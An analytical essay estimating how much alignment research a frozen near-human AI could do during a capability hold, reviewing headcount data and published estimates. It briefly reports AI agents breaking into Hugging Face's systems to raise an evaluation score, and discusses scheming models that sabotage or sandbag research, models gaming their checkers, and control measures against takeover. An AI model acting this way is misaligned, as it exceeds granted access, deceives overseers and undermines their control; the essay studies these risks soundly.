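# How many alignment researchers could a frozen near-human AI replace?

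## What is a researcher-equivalent, and why count them?

Alignment research aims to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, and to find out when they don't. Some researchers try to train models to be honest. Others build tools for looking inside a model, or test whether it behaves differently when its input suggests that nobody is watching. In an essay from his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith divides the work into empirical and conceptual research. Empirical alignment research uses experiments and looks like normal science. Conceptual alignment research consists of arguments that no available experiment settles, so the main check on it is other people thinking it over, which he considers a weak check.

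Human labour for all this is slow and scarce, and AI models might supply more of it. Some proposals would therefore have a developer pause training of more capable models once its best model can do most of a researcher's work, and set many copies of that model to work on alignment. This pause is a capability hold, and the model whose capability stays fixed during it is a frozen model. The proposals mostly concern a near-automation model, one that can do most, but not all, of the tasks in a researcher's job. Carlsmith sets a higher bar. His "alignment MVP" (for "minimum viable product", a phrase from the alignment researcher Jan Leike) is AI labour that safely does every cognitive task in alignment research at least as well as the top human experts.

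The timing of the hold matters a good deal. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that slowing down made little sense in 2023, because the models of that time couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive anyone very effectively, so studying them could reveal little about the dangers of later ones. He thinks today's models are different. A developer that freezes too early gets a poor research subject and a poor research assistant, while one that freezes too late may be relying on a model that is itself dangerous.

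Each month of a hold also adds to the developer's losses, since competitors may catch up and customers may leave. In return, the developer gets research. Suppose the frozen model does the work of 50 extra people. A one-year hold then adds 50 researcher-years (a researcher-year is the work of one full-time human researcher in one year), and the case for waiting depends mostly on what the humans do with the time. If the model does the work of 50,000 people, one month adds more than 4,000 researcher-years. Carlsmith lists too little time, and too little computing capacity, money or staff, among the ways a developer could fail even with an alignment MVP. Judging whether a hold is long enough therefore requires an estimate of how much work gets done per month.

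### From chips to researcher-equivalents

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which average about three quarters of an English word. Training creates the model, and inference is running the trained model to produce tokens. During a capability hold, chips that would have trained the next model can run inference instead. Developers own chips of several makes and generations, so estimates usually express capacity in H100-equivalents, with one Nvidia H100 chip as the unit.

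Many instances of the same model can run at once. Each instance is called a copy and works on its own stream of text. A copy's serial speed is how fast it gets through a chain of thought, as a multiple of a human's pace. Extra copies can't always substitute for serial speed. A hundred people working for a month put in the same hours as one person working for a hundred months, but only the one person can work through eight years of steps that each depend on the last. A copy with a serial speed of 10 could do those steps in ten months.

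The remaining unit is the conversion rate, the number of tokens a model needs to match one hour of a human researcher's work. This rate is hard to determine, partly because the amount of text in a token varies between models. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's. He was discussing a different measure, but the same difference means that a conversion rate measured on one company's model may not hold for another's.

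With these terms in place, the general formula is short. In words:

researcher-equivalents = tokens produced per day × alignment share ÷ tokens that match one human working day × quality discount

In symbols:

R = q × (T × a) ÷ (8 × c)

T is the number of tokens the developer's chips would produce in a day if they ran only inference, and a is the alignment share, the fraction of computing capacity that goes to alignment research. The conversion rate is c, and 8 is the number of hours in a working day. The discount q runs from 0 to 1. R is the number of researcher-equivalents. One researcher-equivalent is AI labour that yields as much research progress as one full-time human researcher working eight-hour days.

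Suppose a developer has 1,000 H100-equivalents, each producing 100 tokens per second. (These numbers are invented to keep the arithmetic easy, and real developers have far more chips.) Over the 86,400 seconds in a day, the chips produce 8.64 billion tokens, which is T. With an alignment share of one tenth, 864 million of those go to alignment. If 100,000 tokens match an hour of human work, then 800,000 match an eight-hour working day, and the alignment tokens match 1,080 working days. With a quality discount of one half, R is 540 researcher-equivalents. A six-month hold would yield 270 researcher-years from the AI alone.

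The calculation assumes the whole alignment share is used to generate tokens. Experiments need chips too, so any chips a developer reserves for them must first be subtracted from the total.

The quality discount, q, is the easiest input to misuse. If somebody has measured c by checking how many tokens a model needs to produce research as good as a human's, the measurement already includes quality, so q should be 1. A further discount would count the same weakness twice. More often, c comes from a cruder estimate, such as how many words a person might think or write in an hour. In that case q has to account for everything the estimate leaves out: tasks the model can't do at all, bad choices of problem, and results that turn out to be wrong.

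Carlsmith's essay gives several reasons to expect a low q in some areas. The field is young, so there are few examples of good work to train a model on and few experts to grade its output. A model may also learn to satisfy whoever checks its work without doing the work well. He separately considers scheming, in which a model secretly pursues power and sabotages its research or holds back its best efforts. A large T is not reassuring if the model is scheming. He also divides the field into empirical and conceptual research. Because q may be fairly high for empirical research and much lower for conceptual research, one average hides the difference. He does expect empirical research to help with conceptual research, since AI systems doing empirical work could test and improve the methods people use to judge everything else.

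### Copies, researcher-equivalents and the progress multiplier

People discussing these estimates sometimes confuse three quantities that can differ by orders of magnitude: the number of copies of the AI running, the number of researcher-equivalents, and the progress multiplier, which is how many times faster research advances than it would with today's human researchers alone.

In the example above, the chips working on alignment produce 10,000 tokens per second. If each copy writes 50 tokens per second, the chips can run 200 copies, which amount to 540 researcher-equivalents. The second number is higher because each copy works faster than a human and for more hours. A copy writes 180,000 tokens an hour, equivalent to 1.8 hours of human work, and runs 24 hours a day instead of 8. Each copy therefore does 5.4 human working days of work per day before the quality discount, and 2.7 after it.

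A second developer might run 100,000 copies at the same speed, but with a model that is less efficient at research. The model makes many attempts at each problem and discards most of them, so it uses 5 million tokens to match one human hour. It is also worse at choosing what to work on, so q is one tenth. The 100,000 copies write 432 billion tokens a day, and the formula gives 1,080 researcher-equivalents.

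Getting from there to a progress multiplier takes two more assumptions. Say that 1,000 humans already work in the field, and that doubling the number of researchers makes research only about 1.4 times as fast, because people working in parallel repeat each other's work and wait for the same results. The two cases then compare as follows.

| | First developer | Second developer |
|---|---|---|
| Copies running | 200 | 100,000 |
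| Tokens to match one human hour | 100,000 | 5 million |
| Quality discount | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Researcher-equivalents | 540 | 1,080 |
| Progress multiplier | about 1.2 | about 1.4 |

The second developer runs 500 times as many copies but gets only twice the labour. Its research goes about 1.4 times as fast as it would with humans alone. Someone who heard only that 100,000 AI researchers were working on alignment would probably imagine a much larger effect.

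Some evidence about speed comes from inside a developer, though it concerns research on making models more capable. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, spent about 11 weeks with Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks around twice as fast as a year earlier, and it credited much of the change to help from AI, as Chan and Huamani (2026) reported for the Associated Press in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. This isn't quite a progress multiplier, because AI was already giving some help a year earlier, so the estimate could understate AI's total effect. It also includes the effects of whatever else changed at the company over the year, which could make AI's effect look larger than it was. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agreed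 with many of METR's conclusions but wrote that it is hard to say exactly how much AI speeds up the company's research, in a post that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduced. He added that METR found AI unable, so far, to make the most important contributions to model training on its own. The speedup of around two at a leading developer is useful context for estimates of hundreds of thousands of AI copies.

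### The calls to slow down in 2026

The question was fairly academic until developers began to stop training runs. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to raise their score on a cybersecurity evaluation. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the breach forced the company to pause its model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). That summer, 1,224 employees of AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support the tools needed to pace AI development, which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) reprinted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. They did not ask for an immediate slowdown, but Amodei did in September. He wrote that if slowing down gave developers "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical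 levels of capability, and they used that time for alignment, the risk of something going seriously wrong would fall greatly.

In November, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that developers agree on common limits and stay below them until their ability to monitor AI behaviour reaches a concrete milestone. The limits would be based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, Pachocki expects AI to help with alignment and monitoring, but doubts that this help will keep up with the full acceleration AI could bring to pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. If he is right, the progress multiplier for capability research will exceed the one for alignment, and running more copies on both won't close the gap, but keeping models below the agreed limits would, at least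 for as long as developers do so.

According to CNA's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*, Anthropic then announced on 30 November that it had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It also said that for 14 days after training any new frontier model, it would not use that model for research on future ones.

None of this amounts to a full capability hold. Amodei's September essay says that pacing does not mean halting model training, and Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls a pause in AI development both infeasible and undesirable. OpenAI stopped both training and evaluating its most capable models for a time in September, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), but a hold is meant to keep the best model in use. Pachocki's limits come closest.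 Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, examine a simple version in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, in which nobody trains a model with lower perplexity for at least the next few months. They think it would do some good, though less than other ways of pacing. They argue that developers could game the measure, and Pachocki himself concedes that it misses advances made outside pretraining. A model could stay within the limit and still become more capable, in which case it isn't frozen. OpenAI and Google also kept releasing new models in November, according to thezvi's *AI #196*.

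The six-week delay gives some sense of scale. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic is moving more than 100 additional employees to safety projects. A hundred people working for six weeks come to about 12 researcher-years, and some of those people will work on security, which isn't alignment research. The invented developer with 1,000 chips and 540 researcher-equivalents would get about 62 researcher-years in the same six weeks. Over the year or two that Amodei hopes for, it would get between 540 and 1,080 researcher-years.

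## How many people do alignment research today?

The comparison of the two invented developers assumed a field of 1,000 human researchers. In September 2025, the most detailed public count, Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, estimated that only about 600 full-time equivalents worked on technical AI safety, with another 500 in non-technical work such as policy, governance and advocacy. (One full-time equivalent is one person working full time or two working half time.) His 2022 count had about 300 in technical work and 100 in non-technical work.

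Nearly all alignment research falls under the technical heading, so 600 is a more useful number to divide by than the combined total of 1,100, which includes lobbyists and civil servants.

### How McAleese counted

McAleese listed every technical AI safety organisation he could find and estimated the staff of each. Three of the 70 organisations on the list have closed, and the other 67 have an estimated 604 full-time equivalents in total. He based each estimate, which he calls an "intuitive guess", on the organisation's team page, LinkedIn and the research it had produced.

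The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, is the largest entry, with 50 people. Anthropic has 40, METR 31, Google DeepMind 30, OpenAI 15 and Meta 5. More than half of the active organisations have five people or fewer, and some entries are a single professor's research group or one independent researcher.

Readers suggested several corrections. One noticed that Apart Research was listed twice, and McAleese removed the duplicate, which lowered his total from 620 to 604. Most of the others thought he had counted too few people. One estimated that Google DeepMind's safety team had more than 40. A researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI thought it had about 18 people rather than the 10 on the list, and added that many Chinese groups were missing.

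Another reader argued more generally that McAleese was probably still missing people, because he kept discovering researchers who had been in the field for years. His new data showed more than 100 technical researchers in 2016, while his 2022 post had shown fewer than 50 for the same year. The reader guessed that the true current number was 50 to 100% higher than his estimate, or roughly 900 to 1,200 people. McAleese agreed that adding organisations had raised many of his figures, but he also pointed to a change in method. The new model gives each organisation its present staff in every year since it was founded, which inflates the early years. Some of the upward revision therefore comes from the model, and the reader's correction may be too large.

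### Who gets left out, and who shouldn't be in

A list of organisations misses people who do alignment research elsewhere. A university researcher who spends half her time on alignment is half a full-time equivalent, but she won't appear if her group doesn't call itself a safety group. The 2022 count included some of these people because it drew on recent authors on the Alignment Forum, a website for alignment research, and had a separate group of about 80 independent researchers, academics and trainees. The 2025 list has no such group.

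Researchers at AI companies are even harder to count. McAleese tried to count teams that work full time on technical safety or interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model), but his figures for their size are guesses based largely on published agendas and papers. He acknowledges that many other employees may sometimes work on safety. The four developers named above account for only 90 of the 604 people in his count. If each really had twice as many, the total would rise by 15%.

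The list also includes people who don't work on alignment, because technical AI safety covers protection against misuse as well as research on what models aim for. By McAleese's categories, 21 of the 604 people work at AI security organisations, 5 on forecasting and 2 on the risk that bad values or institutions become permanent. Removing them barely changes the total, but the 100 people at three evaluations organisations are harder to classify. Some of them test whether models deceive their users, which is alignment research, and some test whether models could help with a cyberattack, which isn't. Leaving out all four categories reduces the total to 476.

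That breakdown is still rough because each organisation gets only one category, so all 40 people at Anthropic, for example, count as interpretability researchers. But it suggests that few people specialise in theory. Active organisations labelled "agent foundations" (the mathematical study of how an ideal agent would reason and choose) have 8 people, and the one labelled "theoretical" has 4. Even if several times as many people do conceptual alignment research inside other groups, AI labour that was good at this research would add to a very small part of the field.

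### Rival counts

*How AI could create the world's biggest problems*, a February 2026 article by Zershaaneh Qureshi for the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, gives a larger figure of "a few thousand" people. The article starts from McAleese's 2025 total of 1,100 rather than making an independent count. It judges that total a probable undercount, because McAleese counted only people at organisations that present themselves as working on AI safety, and then gives the higher number without a breakdown.

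The estimate also covers much more than alignment research. The article is about the most important risks from AI that can match humans at most cognitive tasks, including engineered bioweapons, seizures of power by small groups, and the treatment of AI systems that may have interests of their own. 80,000 Hours' *Risks from power-seeking AI systems* repeats the estimate and adds that not all of these people work specifically on power-seeking. If "a few thousand" means 3,000, and technical work has the same share as in McAleese's count, then about 1,600 people would be in technical safety. A baseline of 2,000 alignment researchers is therefore possible, but requires a generous reading of the figure.

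Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, gave a somewhat stronger opinion when a reader of his newsletter asked how many people worked on each risk. He was "pretty confident", based on knowing the organisations, that thousands rather than tens of thousands of people worked on misalignment. He didn't separate researchers from others working on the problem. He also mentioned that 80,000 Hours had commissioned newer, unpublished estimates from a superforecaster, a person with an unusually good forecasting record.

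The older estimates from 80,000 Hours were close to McAleese's. In *How many people are working (directly) on reducing existential risk from AI?*, Hilton (2023) raised the organisation's estimate from 300 people to 400, with a 90% confidence interval from 200 to 1,000. About three quarters of the 400 did technical research, which again comes to 300 people. Hilton thought another 800 or so worked in complementary roles supporting the research, but was highly uncertain about that number. Including them would bring the total for January 2023 to about 1,200.

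Another approach is to count by research topic. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) sorts the year's work into research directions, and its accompanying table gives a staff range for many of them. The ranges are very wide, such as 10 to 100 full-time equivalents for monitoring a model's written reasoning, as you'd expect when the reviewers spent only about two hours on each entry. Adding up dozens of these ranges wouldn't give a better total than McAleese's, and it would count people who work in several directions more than once.

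### Growth since 2010

McAleese fitted exponential curves to the years from 2010 to 2025 and found annual growth of 24% for technical organisations and 21% for the people in them. For non-technical work, both rates were about 30%. One reader compared the 21% with data on capability research and thought that field was growing by about 30 to 40% a year. If so, alignment researchers are becoming a smaller share of all AI researchers even though their number is rising.

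The 21% growth estimate is unreliable because the model uses each organisation's current staff count for every year since its founding. For example, it counts 30 safety researchers at Google DeepMind in 2010. A reader who remembered the field in 2015 guessed that at most 30 people were then doing what he would have called research on existential risk from AI. The model's figure for that year is about 50, which McAleese agreed was too high. Overcounting researchers in the early years makes later growth look slower than it was.

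Comparing his two totals instead gives growth of 26% a year, since the count doubled in three years. This method errs in the opposite direction and overstates growth, because some of the doubling comes from organisations that existed in 2022 but weren't on the first list. His 2022 model predicted 484 technical people for 2025, about 20% fewer than he eventually counted.

If the field grows by 21% a year, the 604 people in September 2025 would become about 730 in September 2026 and 880 a year later. Nobody appears to have published a full count for 2026, but there are signs that the field has grown. Anthropic is moving more than 100 employees to safety projects, over twice as many as McAleese listed for the whole company, although some of them will do security work. AI safety research fellowships may also produce 2,000 to 2,500 graduates in 2026. MATS, one of the most selective, reports that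 80% of its fellows from before 2025 went on to work in the field. Other programmes probably place fewer, but if only one graduate in ten found a full-time technical job, that would add 200 to 250 people, at least a third of the 2025 count.

### What the baseline does to a ratio

Suppose a frozen model supplied 200,000 researcher-equivalents. The table shows how many times larger than the human field that would be.

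| Human baseline | People | 200,000 researcher-equivalents as a multiple |
|---|---|---|
| McAleese's 2022 count | 300 | about 670 |
| His 2025 count, without evaluations, security, forecasting and lock-in | 476 | about 420 |
| His 2025 count | 600 | about 330 |
| His 2025 count, doubled for missing people | 1,200 | about 170 |
| A generous reading of "a few thousand" | 2,000 | 100 |

Someone could therefore defensibly report the same AI workforce as 330 or 100 times the size of the field. Using the 2022 figure of 300 is worse, because it doubles the ratio compared with 2025 even though the number of chips is the same.

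The baseline affects the progress multiplier but not the number of researcher-years from a hold. If extra researchers bring diminishing returns, the multiplier changes less than the ratio does. Under the earlier assumption that doubling the researchers makes research about 1.4 times as fast, a field of 600 would speed up about 18 times and a field of 2,000 about 10 times.

### A new graduate or a research leader?

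All of these counts treat one full-time equivalent as interchangeable with another, but a few senior people choose the problems that many others work on, while a recent graduate may need months of supervision before producing anything useful. Hiring managers complain that they have too few senior researchers to supervise newcomers, so they look for applicants who can already work independently. The fellowships could double the headcount without doing much to ease this shortage.

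In 2023, Leopold Aschenbrenner, who later worked on alignment at OpenAI, thought 300 alignment researchers was plausible on a generous count, compared with perhaps 100,000 people working on machine learning, a ratio of about 300 to 1. The machine learning figure was a rough estimate based on the 30,000 people who had attended a single conference. It would be far smaller if it counted only researchers who push the state of the art forward, as McAleese had argued it should in 2022. Aschenbrenner also noted that OpenAI, a company of roughly 400 people, had about seven on its team for aligning models more capable than their human supervisors.

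Aschenbrenner's main complaint was about what the 300 were doing. Many, he wrote, worked on theory with little connection to real models, and most of the rest worked on things vaguely related to the problem or on techniques that he expected to fail once models surpassed the people supervising them. He still thought alignment was solvable, and wanted the best machine learning researchers and billion-dollar projects to take it on. He believed that alignment was an experimental machine learning problem, whereas a reader who thinks the conceptual questions matter most might keep the theorists and discount the experimenters. Either of them would count far fewer than 300 people working on what they considered the hard part.

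Price's law is a rule of thumb that the square root of the number of people in a field produces half of the output. In a field of 600, about 25 people would do half the work. Each of them would contribute 12 times as much as the average researcher, and each of the other 575 about half as much. Nobody has shown that alignment research follows this rule, and it is easier to count a field's papers than to measure its progress.

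If it did, the meaning of "200,000 researcher-equivalents" would depend heavily on which human the model had matched. If the model matched one of the 575, the AI workforce would equal about 104,000 average researchers, or 170 times the field rather than 330. If it matched one of the 25, the workforce would equal 2.4 million, or 4,000 times the field. The second figure is implausible because research leaders contribute partly by deciding what other people should work on, and 200,000 leaders can't all do that for a field of 600. The first is closer to what a near-automation model would probably offer, at least early on. A model that works like a capable graduate still needs someone to choose its problems and judge its results, and the field already lacks people who do that well.

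## What have people estimated for alignment research in particular?

Few people have tried to estimate how much alignment research a frozen model could do. Lukas Finnveden, then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, tried in 2023, starting from the number of chips. He imagined a "cautious coalition" of AI developers some months ahead of its competitors. The coalition keeps pace with them until any further advance would carry a significant risk of AI systems seizing power. It then stops advancing capabilities and puts all its effort into alignment research until the others catch up.

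Finnveden concluded that each month of lead would yield as much work as 15,000 human researchers do in 15 months. The AI could do 15 months of work in one because it thinks faster than a person and runs day and night.

### How Finnveden got to 15,000 researchers

In Finnveden's example, the coalition has trained its model for a year on a quarter of the world's GPUs and TPUs, the two main kinds of AI chip. During the hold, it runs copies of the model on those chips and gets about 20 million tokens per second. He took this number from his earlier post, *Before smart AI, there will be many mediocre or specialized AIs*, which argues that training a model takes far more computation than running it. Anyone with enough chips to train a model can therefore run many copies of it afterwards.

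To get the 20 million, Finnveden starts from his estimate that the world's GPUs and TPUs could perform about 4 × 10²¹ operations per second in early 2023. A quarter of that is 10²¹, or roughly a million H100-equivalents. He assumes the chips achieve half of their peak performance. A year of training would then produce a model with 11 trillion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns), if the coalition followed the "Chinchilla" rule for matching a model's size to the amount of text it trains on. Writing one token takes about two operations per parameter, or 22 trillion in total. At half of peak, the chips could write about 23 million tokens per second. Finnveden uses that figure in a footnote and rounds it to 20 million in his main text.

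The quarter is less realistic than it sounds because, as Finnveden noted, most of the world's capacity was on chips poorly suited to running the best models. His number is closer to what manufacturers could supply if they switched to making AI chips.

Next comes the conversion rate. Finnveden assumes that 100 tokens lead, on average, to as much alignment progress as one second of a human researcher's work, and that the model does this work safely. That is 360,000 tokens per hour. He also guesses that each copy writes 50 tokens per second. (The models of the time wrote 10 to 100, and he wasn't sure whether later ones would be faster or slower.)

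At that speed, a single copy would need two seconds to do one second of human work. To speed this up, Finnveden assumes that ten copies can share the job, each writing 10 of the 100 tokens, so that the team does five seconds of human work every second. The team also works 24 hours a day instead of 8, so it does 15 months of human work in a month.

Splitting the tokens between ten copies affects the speed of the work but not the total amount of labour. If the 100 tokens had to be generated one after another, the same chips would supply ten times as many researchers, each working at only 1.5 times a human's pace.

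### Redoing the footnote

The footnote that derives the 15,000 seems to contain a mistake. As printed, it divides 600 billion by 15 and gets 15,000, so at least one step is missing. The 600 billion has the wrong unit, but it matches the number of researcher-seconds of work the model does in a month. The missing step is to convert those seconds into months of human work. Finnveden's answer requires counting 24-hour working days in a human month, but he had already used eight-hour days to get the speed of 15.

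| Step | 24-hour day in the total | Eight-hour day throughout |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher-seconds of work per second | 230,000 | 230,000 |
| Researcher-months of work per month | 230,000 | 690,000 |
| Speed of each researcher, relative to a human | 15 | 15 |
| Number of researchers | about 15,000 | about 46,000 |

Counting copies gives the same answer as the last column. At 50 tokens per second each, 460,000 copies produce 23 million tokens per second and make up 46,000 teams of ten.

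The general formula from earlier also gives a matching result. The chips produce about 2 trillion tokens per day, all used for alignment, and eight hours of human work take 2.88 million tokens. Dividing the first number by the second gives 690,000 researcher-equivalents. No quality discount is applied because Finnveden defined his 100 tokens by the progress they yield.

His inputs therefore imply about 57,500 researcher-years for every month of lead, three times the 18,750 implied by his stated result. His post still gives the lower number. Either way, the AI workforce would be far larger than today's field. The higher estimate of 690,000 is more than 1,100 times the 600 people in McAleese's count.

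Finnveden also considered a model trained with 1,000 times as much computation, in four months instead of twelve. Under the Chinchilla rule, the model would be about 32 times larger and trained on about 32 times as much text, so generating each token would take about 32 times as much computation. If training still took a year, the developer would need 1,000 times as many chips, which could generate about 32 times as many tokens per second. Finishing in a third of the time requires three times as many chips again, so the number of tokens per second rises about 100-fold in total. Finnveden's result is 1.5 million researchers working for 15 months. With the eight-hour day used throughout, it would be 4.6 million, or 69 million researcher-equivalents.

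That variant needs 3,000 times as many chips as the first, which is 750 times the world's total in early 2023. No single developer will have that many for a long time, if ever.

He also mentioned that the coalition could get more labour by running the model at lower numerical precision or training a smaller model to imitate it. He thought it might get 10 to 1,000 times more researcher-hours if it kept finding efficiencies like these without making its models more dangerous. This would still count as a capability hold, since the coalition would be making its model more efficient but no more capable.

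### The 100 tokens

Finnveden wrote that he "more-or-less made up" the figure of 100 tokens per second of human work, and asked for better analysis of how much useful work developers could safely get from AI. The estimate is inversely proportional to the token figure, so if the model needed 1,000 tokens to match a second of human work, the 690,000 researcher-equivalents would fall to 69,000, and at 10,000 tokens to 6,900.

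Whether 100 tokens is enough depends on how much of the text is useful. The allowance seems fairly generous, since each of the ten copies writes about 450 words per minute of human work, around three times as fast as people talk. But a researcher who spends an hour finding the flaw in an experiment may have only a few sentences' worth of useful thoughts, and a model might write a million tokens without finding the flaw.

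One reader pointed out that the number of tokens needed for a second of research also affects how hard such a model would be to build. At 1,000 tokens or more, developers would have to let the model write between 50,000 and a million tokens before they could tell it whether it had done well. At 10 tokens or fewer, he expected training to be easy and progress to be quick.

Developers can also spend more tokens on each problem to get better answers. A later comment on *Before smart AI, there will be many mediocre or specialized AIs* concedes that if this works well enough, "many mediocre AIs" may be a misleading description of what the chips are doing. It suggests counting the total computation spent running models instead. That seems to me a sensible measure of resource use, but it leaves the conversion rate just as uncertain, because the same chips could be running many weak researchers or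 a few good ones.

Finnveden had other doubts about his estimate. An AI researcher won't have the same mix of talents as a human one, so he thought it might be more realistic to assume that AI takes over research tasks one at a time. A model might also be safe to use before anyone is confident that it is, and a careful coalition would have to wait until it was confident. Someone could also steal the model, which would immediately end the coalition's lead.

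He also worried that human supervisors would hold the research back. If the AI researchers invented new programming languages and wrote huge programs in them, a human would struggle to judge whether a given line introduced a vulnerability. On his figures of 600 people and 690,000 researcher-equivalents, each supervisor would have about 25 seconds to check a full day of one researcher's work.

### A thousand years of work in a week

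Jan Leike described a similar workforce without doing the arithmetic. In July 2023 he co-led OpenAI's superalignment team, which aimed to build an automated alignment researcher. In *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), an AXRP podcast interview, he said that if AI capabilities started to improve very quickly, a really good way to keep up would be to have automated researchers that do "thousands of years of equivalent work within every week", which humans could never do.

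People sometimes repeat this as 1,000 years in a week. That version appears in *Could We Automate AI Alignment Research?*, a post inspired by the interview. The post treats it as a 52,000-fold speedup, since 1,000 years contain 52,000 weeks. By Amdahl's law, under which the tasks left to humans limit the total speedup, AI would have to do about 99.998% of the work. The post calls this unrealistic and offers an alternative estimate. If a paper takes 100 hours to write and a human needs one hour to read and evaluate it, having AI do all the writing would make research 100 times as fast, which gives about two years of research per week.

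But "years of equivalent work" could just as well mean researcher-years. Doing 1,000 researcher-years of work in a week would take the equivalent of 52,000 researchers, which is a lot but much less outlandish than a 52,000-fold speedup. Finnveden's inputs imply about 13,000 researcher-years per week, and his published result implies about 4,300. On this reading, Leike's "thousands" is consistent with both.

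The alternative in the post could also produce 1,000 years of work per week. A 100-fold speedup gives one researcher about two years of work per week, so it would take about 520 researchers with the same help, slightly fewer than McAleese counted. However, each of them would have to evaluate 40 papers a week, and an hour per paper is very little time to decide whether a new alignment technique works.

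Leike wanted each generation of automated researchers to help align the next, more capable one, starting with a model about as smart as the people building it, so he didn't have a capability hold in mind. He didn't specify any hardware in the quoted remarks. He also said that OpenAI had had little success using GPT-4, its best model at the time, for alignment research. *Could We Automate AI Alignment Research?* offers a guess that AI systems well short of human level might double a researcher's productivity but probably wouldn't do much more. If that's right, a developer that froze its AI too early would miss nearly all of the benefit.

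### Can alignment research go 30 times as fast?

Other estimates are of the speed of research rather than the number of workers. In a 2023 comment exchange, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, suggested using roughly human-level AI systems to speed up software-based research, including alignment, by a factor of more than 30. The developer would rely on control, meaning monitoring and restrictions that are supposed to prevent a catastrophe even if the AI is misaligned. He didn't say how many chips this would take.

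His critic in the exchange, who admitted preferring theoretical work, thought the multiplier would vary hugely between kinds of research and be lowest for the most important ones. The critic found a 30-fold speedup plausible for patching specific problems in ways that wouldn't carry over to much more capable models. AI could produce a lot of experimental evidence quickly, but the critic expected the hard part to be knowing which questions to ask. Humans couldn't absorb a month of theoretical progress in a day, even if AI could make it that fast. And if humans let the AI set the direction of research, the control measures might no longer keep people safe.

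The critic also argued that theoretical alignment groups could already hire more very smart people but mostly don't. If 20 extra mathematicians wouldn't help these groups much, the critic saw little reason to think 20,000 copies of a model would.

Greenblatt replied that AI differs from extra staff because of its serial speed. Theory can be hard to divide between people, so adding staff helps little, but doing the work faster can still help. He thought a speedup of 5 to 10 times should be quite doable for theory. He wasn't confident about 30 times, though it didn't seem impossible. His example was the Alignment Research Center's theory team, which as he understood it spends much of its time on relatively straightforward mathematical problems. A model that solved those very quickly would speed up the team a great deal.

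The critic granted that a speedup of 5 to 10 times wasn't implausible if researchers spend most of their time on well-defined problems, but suspected that many theorists don't. The two therefore ended up closer on theory than they had started. The difference between 5 and 30 times still matters. Suppose alignment needs ten years of experiments and ten years of theory at today's pace, and both can be done in parallel. The experiments would take four months at 30 times the speed, but the theory would take two years at 5 times, so it would be only half finished at the end of a one-year hold.

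Greenblatt and the critic disagreed more about what the research has to achieve. Greenblatt thought that during the hold, humans and AI could aim just for trustworthy AI researchers of about human level, which could then take over the harder problem of aligning vastly superhuman systems. Humans and AI could also experiment on the actual models they were worried about, which nobody could do in 2023. The critic suspected that making a human-level system trustworthy would take much the same understanding as aligning a more capable one. If so, Greenblatt's target isn't much easier, and the slow theoretical work can't wait.

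If doubling the researchers makes research about 1.4 times as fast, as assumed earlier, a multiplier of 30 would take 900 times today's labour, or about 540,000 researcher-equivalents for a field of 600. Finnveden's inputs would be just enough, giving a multiplier of about 34, but his published result would give about 19. This comparison ignores serial speed, which Greenblatt was mainly counting on.

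He put the risk of catastrophe at 1 to 5% for each year spent in this position, which he called very bad in absolute terms. He would have preferred an internationally coordinated pause of perhaps 20 years.

### Two years near human level

In a later exchange, Greenblatt argued for a pause of about two years once AI can automate all safety-relevant work. General capability would stay fixed, but companies could keep deploying their models and might also train cheaper or faster ones.

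He thought that without a pause, AI might go from matching expert researchers to far surpassing them in less than a year, and possibly in less than four months. Developers would spend only about 3 to 20% of their effort on alignment in that time. Taking 7% as typical, he compared a few months at 7% with two years at 70%. The second scenario lasts ten times as long and devotes ten times the share of effort to alignment, so it yields about 100 times as much alignment work.

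Greenblatt guessed that the pause, with 100 times as much work, would cut the risk of a misaligned AI takeover by a half or maybe a third. He put the overall risk at about 30%, which, if it applied here, would leave roughly 15 to 20%. These are one person's rough judgements, but he favours the idea, and they imply steeply diminishing returns. He wouldn't expect a pause with twice the chips to be anywhere near twice as good.

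The person Greenblatt was arguing with doubted that much productive safety research would happen during a pause, because good research depends on seeing how the technology behaves in the real world. That objection is strong against a pause in which everything stops, but weaker against this one because the frozen model would stay in use. Greenblatt added that very fast progress would cause the same problem, since nobody would have time to learn from one model before the next arrived.

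This exchange doesn't include a count of AI workers, but Greenblatt has explained elsewhere when he thinks such counts make sense. If an AI is at least as good as the top human experts at everything, it can replace a person in any part of the work. The number of "human equivalents" is then a lower bound, because the AI will be far better than people at some tasks. If an AI is excellent at some tasks and poor at others, as a near-automation model is, the count doesn't necessarily mean much. The model's researcher-equivalents are an average over tasks, and that average will be much too optimistic if the rest of the work has to wait for tasks the model can't do.

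### Billions of researchers in Plan A

By far the largest estimates accompany *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project released in July 2026. Greenblatt wrote it with Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean, Brendan Halstead, Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo (*AI 2040 Plan A thread*). The scenario proposes delaying superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, until 2040 (Axios, *First look*, 2026).

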